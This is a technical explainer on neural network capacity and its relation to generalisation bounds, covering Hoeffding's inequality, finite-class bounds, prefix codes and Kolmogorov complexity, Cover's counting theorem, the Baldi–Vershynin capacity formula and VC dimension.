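# Neural network capacity and its relation to VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and minimum description length

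## Learning from a sample and describing functions in bits

The capacity of a neural network measures how many different functions the network can compute. Training changes the network's weights, which are the numbers attached to its connections, but leaves its architecture, the layout of layers and connections, fixed. Each setting of the weights gives a function from inputs to outputs, and capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions these settings give. An architecture that can compute 1,024 functions has a capacity of 10 bits, so 10 binary digits are enough to specify which of those functions a trained network computes.

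Learning theory, the mathematical study of inference from samples, has several other measures of how rich a set of functions is, including VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and metric entropy. Minimum description length similarly measures the complexity of a single function. All of them bear on a practical problem, which is that a network that labels its training data correctly may still do badly on new data. The richer the set of functions the network came from, the weaker the evidence that its success in training will carry over.

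### One function, fixed in advance

The theory is simplest for binary classification. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as an image or a string of $n$ bits, with a label $y$ that is 0 or 1. A learner receives a training sample $S$ of $m$ examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution. It uses the sample to choose a function $h$ from a hypothesis class $H$, the set of functions available to it. For a neural network, $H$ contains every function that the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights.

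The training error $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is the fraction of the $m$ examples that $h$ mislabels. The true error $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels a new example from the same distribution. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. The goal is a low true error, but the learner can compute only the training error.

Suppose someone writes down $h$ before seeing any data. Each example is then like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability $\mathrm{err}(h)$, and the training error is the observed frequency of "wrong" in $m$ flips. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, limits how far such a frequency strays from the underlying probability:

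$$P\big(|\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. For $\delta=0.05$ that is 4.3 percentage points with a thousand examples and 0.14 points with a million. The bound does not depend on $h$, so a constant function and a network with a billion weights get the same guarantee, provided that each was chosen before seeing the data.

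Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives the inequality by exponentiating. For any $\lambda>0$, the number of mistakes exceeds its mean by at least $m\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda(\text{excess})}$ is at least $e^{\lambda m\varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity seldom exceeds its mean by a large factor) bounds the probability of such an excess by the mean of the exponential divided by $e^{\lambda m\varepsilon}$. Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of $m$ factors, each at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for a quantity between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most $e^{m\lambda^2/8-\lambda m\varepsilon}$, which is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The factor of 2 in the inequality covers deviations below the mean.

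Independence is necessary here. If all $m$ flips were copies of a single flip of a fair coin, the observed frequency would be 0 or 1 for any $m$, so it would always differ from the true value by one half. The new data must also come from the same distribution as the sample. Seldin's example of a violation is a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and is then applied to Twitter.

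### A function chosen after seeing the data

The argument doesn't hold for a learner, because it picks its function based on how well that function did on the sample. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. Each shot is a fair, if noisy, measurement of that archer's skill. But if enough poor archers turn up, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck, and the winning shot will then overstate that archer's skill.

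Training error can be useless as a guide to true error. Suppose there are $2m$ students, and we want a rule that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. The class contains all $2^{2m}$ possible rules, and the sample consists of $m$ students picked at random. Some rule in the class fits the sample perfectly, but at least half of the students are missing from the sample, and for them the rule can do no better than guess. The training error is therefore 0 and the expected true error is at least 1/4, for every $m$.

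The fixed-function formula applies again when the function is tested on fresh examples, because they played no part in choosing it. It stops applying once someone uses those examples to make another choice. A researcher who compares ten models on a "test set" and keeps the best has used that set as a kind of training data. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies the formula to training error in its simulations as a diagnostic rule and checks how often it holds in practice. The paper cautions that the formula is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate a classifier.

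### Paying for the choice

The standard remedy, called uniform convergence, is to bound the gap for every function in the class at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) centres the theory on the largest gap over all $h$ in $H$. If that gap is small, the gap of the chosen function is small too, however the learner chose it.

For a finite class the proof takes two lines. Call a sample bad for $h$ if the gap of $h$ on that sample exceeds $\varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample is bad for any particular $h$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the sample is bad for some function in $H$ with probability at most $2|H|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,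 every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$|\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The only change from the bound for one function is the term $\ln|H|$. This term is the capacity in bits, $\log_2|H|$, multiplied by $\ln 2$, so each bit adds about 0.693 to the numerator. Doubling the number of functions adds only one bit, which is why extremely large classes can still have useful guarantees.

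For a class of $2^{10{,}000}$ functions, a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, $\ln|H|\approx 6{,}931$ and $\ln(2/\delta)\approx 3.7$, so the bound is $\sqrt{6{,}935/2{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.059$. With 95% confidence, a function from this class with a training error of 10% has a true error below 16%. Nearly all of the 5.9 points come from choosing among so many functions, since the bound for one function fixed in advance would be only 0.14 points. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, bringing it down to one point would take about 35 million examples. The bound reaches 0.5 when the class has about 0.72 bits per example, and 1, where it is vacuous, at about 2.9. The birthday class has 2 bits per example, so its bound is above 0.8, which is consistent with a true error of 1/4 but too loose to be of much use.

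A learner that makes no training errors gets a better rate. A function with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Zhao uses the union bound to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function with no training errors has true error at most $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/m$. In the example of 10,000 bits and a million examples, this is 0.7%, compared with 5.9% from the general bound. The bound is tighter because the proof only has to rule out that a bad function makes no training errors, and does not have to estimate every function's error.

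These proofs depend on how many functions the data could have selected, which can be far fewer than the architecture can represent. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* to explain why AI agents that do machine-learning research overfit less than one might fear. In one of their experiments, an agent trains a series of models and submits each to be checked against validation data that it cannot see. Each time, it receives one bit of feedback, which tells it whether the new model beat the best so far. Given the training data and the random seeds, the validation data can influence the agent only through these bits. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible feedback records by the time of the seventh improvement, or just under 24 bits, so at most about 14 million models could have been the best at that point. For 5,000 validation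 examples, the finite-class bound then limits the gap to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points for the first model submitted. The calculation does not depend on the number of weights in the networks, which may be in the millions. The agents did at least as well with one-bit feedback as with full numerical scores.

The union bound is loose, however, because it adds up probabilities as if no sample could be misleading about two functions at once. If two functions disagree on only one input in a billion, almost exactly the same samples are misleading about both. Seldin points out that the number of candidates matters less than their variety. If $H$ is infinite, which real-valued weights and inputs allow, the bound gives no guarantee, even when the functions in $H$ barely differ.

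### Codes and probabilities

Zhao interprets $\log|H|$ as the length of a description of which function the learner selected from the class $H$. If the functions are numbered, each can be given a name of $\log_2|H|$ bits, rounded up. A code can also give some functions shorter names than others, and information theory limits how short the names can be.

These codes are prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of encoding 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, and a receiver can decode it from left to right without spaces or commas, because the end of each codeword is recognisable as soon as it arrives. Without the prefix property, a message can be ambiguous. If 0, 00 and 000 are all codewords, then 0000 could be 00 twice, or 0 followed by 000.

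Short codewords use up room. Among all infinite binary sequences, a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ begin with any given codeword of length $\ell$. In a prefix code no sequence begins with two different codewords, so these fractions cannot add up to more than 1:

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\le 1.$$

This is Kraft's inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can build a prefix code with those lengths by assigning codewords from shortest to longest. In the example above, the sum is $1/2+1/4+1/8+1/8=1$, so no further codeword can be added. Every code that a receiver can decode unambiguously satisfies the same inequality, so using only prefix codes does not rule out any achievable set of lengths.

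Numbers $2^{-\ell_i}$ that add up to at most 1 look like probabilities, and they can serve as such. Going the other way, a probability $p$ corresponds to a codeword of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. An object with probability 1/8 should get 3 bits, and one with probability one in a million about 20. (Such unequal lengths can also replace the flat $\log_2|H|$ in a generalisation bound.)

If objects really do turn up with probabilities $p_i$, this matching is the best possible on average. The entropy of the distribution is

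$$\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i},$$

and Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the smallest average codeword length of any prefix code lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 the entropy is 1.75 bits, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 attains it exactly, where a fixed-length code would need 2 bits. Entropy is largest when all objects are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. So $\log_2|H|$ is the entropy of a uniformly random choice from $H$: the cost of naming a function when there is no reason to expect one more than another.

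### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is defined for a distribution, not for a single object. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a long and intricate book. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure for individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. In the version used here, the programs form a prefix code, so $\sum_x 2^{-K(x)}\le 1$ by Kraft's inequality.

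The definition depends on the programming language only up to an additive constant. A LISP program can contain a compiler for Java, so the shortest LISP program for any string is at most as long as the shortest Java program plus a fixed amount for the compiler, and the same holds with the languages exchanged. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, states the general result that there is a universal machine $T$ such that for every other machine $F$ some constant $c_F$ satisfies $K_T(x)\le K_F(x)+c_F$ for all $x$. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but for a single short string it can be larger than every other term, so a statement such as "this string has complexity 12" means little without a fixed language.

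Regular strings have low complexity. For example, the first $L$ binary digits of $\pi$ can be described by a fixed program and the number $L$, which together take about $\log_2 L+2\log_2\log_2 L$ bits plus a constant. No string of length $L$ has complexity much more than $L$ bits, because a program can contain the whole string, with about $2\log_2 L$ extra bits to mark where it ends. Most strings have complexity close to this limit, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. At most one string in $2^{20}$, roughly a million, has a complexity 20 bits or more below its length.

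The same applies to functions, because a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits can be written as a table of $2^n$ entries, which is a string of length $2^n$. For $n=20$, nearly all such functions take about a million bits to describe, but the parity function, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd, can be written in one line of code.

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. Suppose one could. Then another program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity above some threshold $n$. That program would need little more than the complexity routine and the number $n$, so for large enough $n$ it would be shorter than the complexity of the string it prints, which is a contradiction. A program can still approximate $K(x)$ from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed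 $x$ so far. The estimates never increase and eventually reach $K(x)$, but there is no general way to tell when they have reached it, since a shorter program that prints $x$ may still be running. Any description length that people report for an actual function therefore comes from some stated code and is, up to a constant, an upper bound on $K$.

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity agree on average. For objects from a computable distribution, the expected $K$ is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. The upper bound holds because a program can include a description of the probabilities and use them, as Shannon's code does, to achieve a short average length.

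### What there is to count

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that generalisation bounds routinely take the form of a square root of complexity divided by sample size, with different measures of complexity. These measures differ in what they count. Capacity counts every function in a class, even when two differ only on a single input that no learner will ever meet. The growth function, from which VC dimension derives, counts labellings of a sample, so functions that agree on all $m$ examples count once. Rademacher complexity also depends only on how the class behaves on a sample. Metric entropy counts functions up to a tolerance, ignoring small disagreements wherever they occur. Description length counts the bits needed to describe one function, and a class with enormous capacity can contain functions that need very few.

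## Capacity as the number of functions an architecture can compute

Even a single neuron has infinitely many weight settings, because each weight can be any real number. But these settings give only finitely many different functions if the inputs come from a finite set and the outputs are binary. *Neuronal Capacity* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2018) defines capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of these functions. *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) estimates this capacity for fully connected networks of any depth.

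Their networks consist of threshold neurons, each with a weight $w_i$ for each input $x_i$ and a bias $b$. A neuron outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b\ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, so it separates the inputs on one side of a hyperplane (a line when $n=2$, a plane when $n=3$) from those on the other. The architecture $A(n_1,\dots,n_L)$ has $n_1$ binary inputs, followed by layers of $n_2,\dots,n_L$ neurons. Each neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before it. $C(n_1,\dots,n_L)$ denotes the architecture's capacity, where the functions counted are those from $\{0,1\}^{n_1}$ to $\{0,1\}^{n_L}$.

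Counting the functions an architecture can compute is easier than describing them. A full description, which Baldi and Vershynin call the functional capacity, specifies exactly which functions the architecture can compute, and it is known in only a few cases. A linear network computes exactly the linear maps whose rank is at most the width of its narrowest layer. The architecture $A(n,2^n,1)$, which has one hidden layer of $2^n$ threshold neurons, can compute every Boolean function of $n$ bits, because each hidden neuron can detect one input string and the output neuron can respond to any chosen subset of them. For most architectures between these extremes, only the approximate number of functions is known.

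The number of functions a network can compute limits how much information training can store in it. Training affects the network's later behaviour only by selecting one of them, and selecting one of $2^C$ functions stores at most $C$ bits. With $W$ weights, that is an average of at most $C/W$ bits per weight.

This holds even for weights of infinite precision. Changing a weight from 0.7 to 0.7000001 usually moves the hyperplane without carrying it past any of the $2^n$ input points, so every output stays the same. Swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections also changes the weights but not the function. Someone who sees only the network's inputs and outputs can't detect these differences. Someone who reads the weights could extract more information, since the digits of one real number could encode a whole library, but none of that extra information affects what the network does.

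### One threshold neuron

There are 16 Boolean functions of two bits, and one threshold neuron can compute 14 of them, which gives a capacity of $\log_2 14\approx 3.8$ bits. It cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, or the negation of XOR. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on the input 00 and 1 on 10 and 01, as XOR does. Then $b<0$, $w_1+b\ge 0$ and $w_2+b\ge 0$. Adding the last two inequalities gives $w_1+w_2+b\ge -b>0$, so the neuron outputs 1 on 11, where XOR is 0. Reversing the inequalities rules out the negation in the same way.

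For more inputs, it helps to start with a different question, which the information theorist Thomas Cover studied in the 1960s. Take $N$ points and label each one 0 or 1. How many of the $2^N$ labellings can a neuron produce? Let $d=n+1$ be the number of its adjustable parameters, the weights and the bias. If the points are in general position, meaning that no more of them lie on a common hyperplane than is unavoidable (no three on a line in the plane, no four on a plane in space, and so on), the answer is

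$$T(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The formula appears in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, although it is usually dated to his 1965 journal paper. The 1964 work credits several earlier authors with equivalent results and traces their proofs to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

The proof adds one point at a time. Any labelling of $N$ points that a neuron can produce extends to the new point in at least one way, because the neuron gives that point some label. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one free parameter, so $T(N,d-1)$ labellings extend in both ways. Hence $T(N+1,d)=T(N,d)+T(N,d-1)$. This is the recurrence of Pascal's triangle, and starting from $T(1,d)=2$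 it gives the sum.

The four corners of a square are in general position, so the formula with $d=3$ gives the correct count, $2(1+3+3)=14$. The eight corners of a cube are not in general position, because each face contains four of them. For the cube, the formula gives only an upper bound of 128, and the true number of threshold functions of three bits is 104.

Dividing $T(N,d)$ by $2^N$ gives the probability that a neuron can produce a random labelling. This equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is 1 up to $N=d$ and, by symmetry, one half at $N=2d$. The lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* approximate it for large $N$ by $\tfrac12\big[1+\mathrm{erf}\big((2d-N)/\sqrt{2N}\big)\big]$, where erf is the error function. The transition sharpens as $d$ grows. With 100 parameters, a neuron can produce more than 99.99% of the labellings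 of 150 points, half of those of 200 points, and fewer than one in a thousand of those of 250. Cover concluded that a threshold neuron has a natural capacity of two patterns per weight.

### The $n^2$ law

To count functions, we count the labellings of all $2^n$ input strings. The strings aren't in general position, but Cover's sum is still an upper bound, and for $n>1$ it is at most $2^{n^2}$.

A lower bound comes from splitting the $n$-dimensional cube into two opposite faces with $2^{n-1}$ corners each. Fix any threshold function on one face. The coordinate that distinguishes the two faces has its own weight, which acts as a separate bias on the second face. As this bias increases, the corners of the second face switch from 0 to 1 one at a time (after a tiny adjustment of the other weights to prevent ties), which gives $2^{n-1}+1$ different functions. Each new input therefore adds at least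 $n-1$ bits of capacity, and summing gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\le C(n,1)\le n^2.$$

In 1989 Yuri Zuev proved that the upper bound is correct to leading order, meaning that $C(n,1)/n^2$ tends to 1 as $n$ grows. In *Neuronal Capacity*, Baldi and Vershynin explain intuitively that about $n$ of the input points closest to the separating hyperplane are enough to determine it, and that naming each point takes $n$ bits.

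Convergence to the limit in Zuev's law can be slow. *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (Irmatov, 2020) traces the history of the lower bounds. One that implies the law is $n^2-10n^2/\ln n$, apart from smaller terms, and it is positive only when $\ln n>10$, or above about 22,000 inputs. Jeff Kahn, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi improved the estimate in 1995 to $n^2-n\log_2 n$, with an error of order $n$. Irmatov derives an asymptotic formula for the number of threshold functions itself, $2\binom{2^n-1}{n}$. For a neuron with 20 inputs, the elementary lower bound is 190 bits and Cover's sum gives an upper bound of 340, so $n^2=400$ is too high by at least 60 bits.

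It may seem odd that a neuron holds two labels per weight in Cover's sense and about $n$ bits per weight in Zuev's. The two results count labellings on different sets of inputs. Write $C(S)$ for the capacity when the inputs come from a finite set $S$ of $m$ points. For $n\geq 4$, Cover's formula implies

$$C(S)\le 1+n\log_2\frac{em}{n}\le n\log_2 m.$$

On $2d$ points in general position, the neuron can produce exactly half of all labellings, so $C(S)=2d-1$ bits, or about two bits per weight. With more points, the neuron cannot produce most labellings, but $C(S)$ keeps growing, by up to about $n$ bits each time the number of points doubles, and reaches roughly $n^2$ bits when $S$ contains all $2^n$ strings.

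### The capacity formula for networks

Baldi and Vershynin prove that, under a condition on the layer sizes,

$$C(n_1,\dots,n_L)\asymp\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}s_k\,n_k\,n_{k+1},$$

where $s_k=\min(n_1,\dots,n_k)$ is the size of the smallest of the first $k$ layers. The symbol $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that don't depend on the architecture. The sum is itself an upper bound, with no extra constant, whenever each layer before the output has at least four units.

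The upper bound follows from the single-neuron results. A network's function depends only on the functions its neurons compute, so its capacity is at most the sum of theirs. A neuron in layer $k+1$ has $n_k$ inputs. The network has only $2^{n_1}$ possible input strings, and a layer of $n_j$ neurons has only $2^{n_j}$ possible outputs, so the neuron receives at most $2^{\min(n_1,\dots,n_k)}$ different strings. By the bound on $C(S)$, its capacity is at most $n_k\min(n_1,\dots,n_k)$, compared with about $n_k^2$ if it could receive all $2^{n_k}$ strings. Multiplying by the $n_{k+1}$ neurons in the layer and adding up the layers gives the formula.

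A narrow layer is therefore a bottleneck for every layer after it. The bound for $A(100,100,100,1)$ is 2,010,000 bits. Shrinking the first hidden layer to 5 neurons reduces the bound to 53,000 bits. The 100 neurons of the second hidden layer contribute only 2,500 of these, because they receive at most 32 different strings.

For $A(20,100,1)$, a network with 20 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, the bound is

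$$20\cdot20\cdot100+20\cdot100\cdot1=42{,}000\text{ bits}.$$

This network has 2,100 weights, so they hold at most 20 bits each on average. Using Cover's sum instead of the simpler $n\log_2 m$ lowers the bound on the total to about 35,500 bits. Specifying an arbitrary Boolean function of 20 bits takes $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ bits, so the network can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. By the $n\log_2 m$ bound, a network with a single hidden layer would need at least 2,497 hidden neurons to compute all of them.

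The lower bound is harder to prove. The hidden layer can compute about $2^{n^2m}$ different maps, but the output neuron might turn many of these into the same final function. Baldi and Vershynin get round this with a technique they call multiplexing. They set aside $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ of the input bits as a selector and choose any $m$ threshold functions $f_1,\dots,f_m$ of the remaining bits. Hidden neuron $i$ outputs 1 when the selector spells the number $i$ and $f_i$ equals 1. One threshold neuron can make both checks if the selector bits have weights large enough to override the others. The output neuron computes the OR of the hidden neurons. Setting the selector to $i$ then turns the whole network into $f_i$, so two different choices of $f_1,\dots,f_m$ always give different functions. It follows that

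$$C(n,m,1)\ge m\,C(n-\lceil\log_2 m\rceil,1).$$

In $A(20,100,1)$, the selector uses 7 of the 20 input bits, leaving 13. Each of the 100 hidden neurons then contributes at least $13\cdot12/2=78$ bits, so the capacity is at least 7,800 bits. If $\log_2 m$ stays small compared to $n$, the upper and lower bounds converge as $n$ grows, and $C(n,m,1)/(n^2m)$ tends to 1.

A second hidden layer adds another problem, because the first layer may produce strings that the second can separate in only a few ways. The proof solves this with a fixed "enrichment" map, which replaces each block of $k$ bits with a string of length $2^k$ containing a single 1. The map spreads the existing strings out in a higher dimension without adding new ones, so threshold neurons can separate them in nearly as many ways as the upper bound allows. For deeper networks, Baldi and Vershynin stack small networks of this kind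 inside the large one and use another selector to choose between them.

The general theorem is much less precise than the result for one hidden layer. It requires $n_j>18\log_2(Ln_k)$ for each layer $j$ and each later layer $k$. $A(20,100,1)$ would need more than 148 inputs to meet this condition, but it has 20, so its lower bound relies on the separate one-hidden-layer argument. The constants are also loose. For four or more hidden layers, the proof shrinks each layer to a sixth of its size, which alone reduces a cubic formula by a factor of 216. Whether the formula is asymptotically exact for deeper networks was an open question in 2019.

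### Shallow and deep networks

Since $\min(n_1,\dots,n_k)\le n_1$, the formula implies that

$$C\le n_1W,$$

a bound that Baldi and Vershynin trace to work by Eric Baum and David Haussler in 1989. No weight can hold more than $n_1$ bits on average, however the neurons are arranged. Networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input reach this limit up to a constant factor, whether they are shallow or deep.

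Depth matters more when the number of neurons is fixed. If $N$ neurons are divided equally among $L$ layers, the capacity is of order $N^3/L^2$, so it falls as layers are added. The table gives the upper bounds for 20 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper bound (bits) | Bits per weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 layer of 100 | 2,100 | 42,000 | 20 |
| 2 layers of 50 | 3,550 | 71,000 | 20 |
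| 5 layers of 20 | 2,020 | 40,400 | 20 |
| 10 layers of 10 | 1,110 | 13,100 | 11.8 |

Splitting the single hidden layer in two increases capacity because it creates many more connections. Splitting it into more layers than that reduces the number of connections and eventually creates bottlenecks as well. Baldi and Vershynin prove that the deepest possible network, with one neuron in each hidden layer, has the smallest capacity.

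Baldi and Vershynin conclude that deep networks compute fewer functions than shallow ones, but more "interesting" ones, and they offer this "structural regularization" as part of the reason deep networks tend not to overfit. Counting supports the claim that deep networks compute fewer functions when the number of neurons is fixed, but it doesn't show that those functions are more interesting, since every function counts equally. To support the claim about interesting functions, they cite Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, who proved in 2016 that a network with two hidden layers of moderate size can compute functions for which a network with one hidden layer would need exponentially many neurons.

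They also give a geometric argument. Suppose a network has two real-valued inputs and 100 neurons in its first hidden layer. Each neuron splits the plane along a line, and the 100 lines cut it into at most 5,051 regions. The network's output is constant on each region, whatever the later layers do. There are up to $2^{5{,}051}$ ways to label the regions, but a single output neuron attached directly to the hidden layer can produce at most about $2^{1{,}230}$ of them. Further layers can produce more complicated labellings. A deep network with the same number of weights would have a smaller first layer, so it would cut the plane into fewer regions but could label them with fewer restrictions.

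I think the bound $C\le n_1W$ limits how well this explains why large networks generalise. A deep network whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as its input has about as much capacity per weight as a shallow one.

### One bit per parameter

Engineers sometimes use a much smaller figure. Friedland, Metere and Krell (2018) give a neuron one bit of capacity per parameter, counting the bias, in *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks*. They sum the capacities of neurons within a layer and cap each later layer's contribution at the number of bits it receives from the previous layer. By this rule, $A(20,100,1)$ has $100\cdot21+100=2{,}200$ bits, about a nineteenth of 42,000.

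For a single neuron with $n$ inputs, the rule measures the VC dimension, $n+1$, which is the number of points in general position that the neuron can label in every possible way. The rule can't be a count of functions. It gives a neuron with two inputs 3 bits, and Friedland and colleagues write that the neuron can therefore memorise 14 Boolean functions, but 3 bits can distinguish only 8. For $A(2,2,1)$, the rule gives 8 bits, which is more than needed, because 4 bits can index all 16 Boolean functions of two bits.

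Their proof wrongly assumes that only the signs of the weights affect a neuron's output, with the sizes acting as scaling factors. A neuron that outputs 1 when $x_1+x_2\ge1.5$ computes AND, while one that outputs 1 when $2x_1+x_2\ge1.5$ copies $x_1$, even though the signs are the same in both. One bit per weight is the right count for a neuron whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. Baldi and Vershynin show that such a neuron has a capacity of exactly $n$ bits if it has no bias and an odd number of inputs $n$. Allowing weights of any size raises this to about $n^2$.

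Other authors use "capacity" to mean the number of randomly labelled examples a network can fit. *Capacity of Two-Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Binary Weights* reports that, by this definition, a network with $h$ hidden neurons and real-valued weights has a capacity between order $W$ and order $W\ln h$. This capacity is a network version of Cover's two patterns per weight, and it can also be far below the number of bits needed to specify a function on all $2^n$ inputs.

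### Other neurons, inputs and layers

Most modern networks don't use thresholds in their hidden layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Baldi and Vershynin pass a ReLU's output through a final threshold with an adjustable bias. They find that this combination has a capacity of $n^2$ to leading order, with $n-1$ bits more than a threshold neuron. The extra bits don't affect the leading term, and they seem to come from counting some functions twice. A positive threshold on a ReLU's output is also a threshold on its weighted sum, so the combination computes only functions that a threshold neuron can already compute.

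Baldi and Vershynin (2019) conjecture that the capacity formula remains essentially correct for networks of ReLUs. The upper-bound proof doesn't apply to these networks, because it requires each hidden layer to output one of finitely many binary strings, and a ReLU layer outputs real numbers that vary continuously with the weights. The capacity is still finite if the network has binary inputs and a threshold at the output.

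With real-valued inputs, even one threshold neuron can compute infinitely many functions. For example, a neuron with a single input $x$ that outputs 1 when $x\ge t$ computes a different function for every real number $t$. Baldi and Vershynin suggest replacing the number of functions with some measure of their volume, but they do not develop the idea. Another option is to use $C(S)$ for a finite set $S$, but the result depends on how the points in $S$ are arranged. A threshold neuron can label 1,024 points on a line in 2,048 ways, which gives a capacity of 11 bits. If the 1,024 points are instead the corners of a 10-dimensional cube, the capacity is at least 45 bits.

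The same counting method applies to several other designs. A neuron that applies its threshold to a polynomial of degree $r$ in its $n$ inputs, instead of a weighted sum, has a capacity of $n^{r+1}/r!$ to leading order. A fully connected recurrent network of $N$ threshold neurons, each receiving the outputs of all $N$, has a capacity of about $N^3$. A convolutional layer applies one set of $q\times q$ weights at every position in an image, so the whole layer has only the capacity of one neuron, about $q^4$ bits.

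Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, return to Cover's question for the case where few of the labels are 1. They take $K$ random points with $n$ coordinates each, where $K$ is much larger than $n$, and give each point the label 1 with probability $q$. A neuron can almost certainly fit the labels if $2Kq\ln(K/n)$ is below $n$, and almost certainly cannot if it is above. With $n=1{,}000$, this allows a million points if only about 72 of them have the label 1. Because that label is so rare, specifying all million labels takes only about 1,100 bits, compared with 2,000 bits for the 2,000 evenly split labels that Cover's result allows.

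The capacity formula does not cover attention layers, which language models use to combine information from different positions in a text. The strength of each connection in these layers depends on the input. A cruder limit applies to every architecture, including those with attention layers. If each of a network's $P$ parameters is stored in $b$ bits, there are at most $2^{bP}$ parameter settings, so the capacity is at most $bP$ bits. This limit can also be tighter than the formula for threshold networks. Including biases, $A(20,100,1)$ has 2,201 parameters, so at 8 bits each, its capacity is at most 17,608 bits, less than half of the 42,000 that the formula gives.

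## The growth function and VC dimension

The finite-class bound gives no guarantee for a threshold neuron with real-valued inputs, because such a neuron can compute infinitely many functions. On any $m$ training inputs, however, the neuron can produce only finitely many labellings, and its training error depends on nothing else. The growth function of a class $H$ is the largest number of labellings that $H$ can produce on $m$ inputs:

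$$\Pi_H(m)=\max_{|S|=m}2^{C(S)}.$$

Its base-2 logarithm is therefore the largest capacity that the class has on any set of $m$ inputs.

For example, a threshold function of a real number $x$ outputs 1 when $x\ge t$ and 0 otherwise. Varying $t$ produces only $m+1$ labellings of $m$ points, because the labelling depends only on how many points are at least $t$. Functions that output 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere produce $m(m+1)/2+1$ labellings. For a threshold neuron with $n$ inputs, the growth function is Cover's count $T(m,n+1)$, which any $m$ points in general position attain.

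### Shattering

A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label those inputs in every possible way. The VC dimension $d$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, $d$ is infinite.

The functions that output 1 when $x\ge t$ have $d=1$. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left point of a pair 1 and the right point 0. Intervals have $d=2$, because no interval gives three points the labels 1, 0, 1 from left to right. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have $d=4$. Given any five points, a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point contains all five. At least one of the five is not among those chosen, and no rectangle can exclude only that point.

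To show that $d$ is at least 3, it is enough to find one set of three points that the class shatters. A neuron with two inputs shatters the corners of a triangle, although it cannot shatter three points on a line. To show that $d$ is less than 4, one must show that the class shatters no set of four points. Cover's formula gives the corresponding result for a neuron with any number $n$ of inputs. On $n+1$ points in general position it gives $2^{n+1}$, which is all the labellings, and on $n+2$ points it gives $2^{n+2}-2$, so at least two labellings are always missing. For the corners of a square, the missing two are XOR and its negation.

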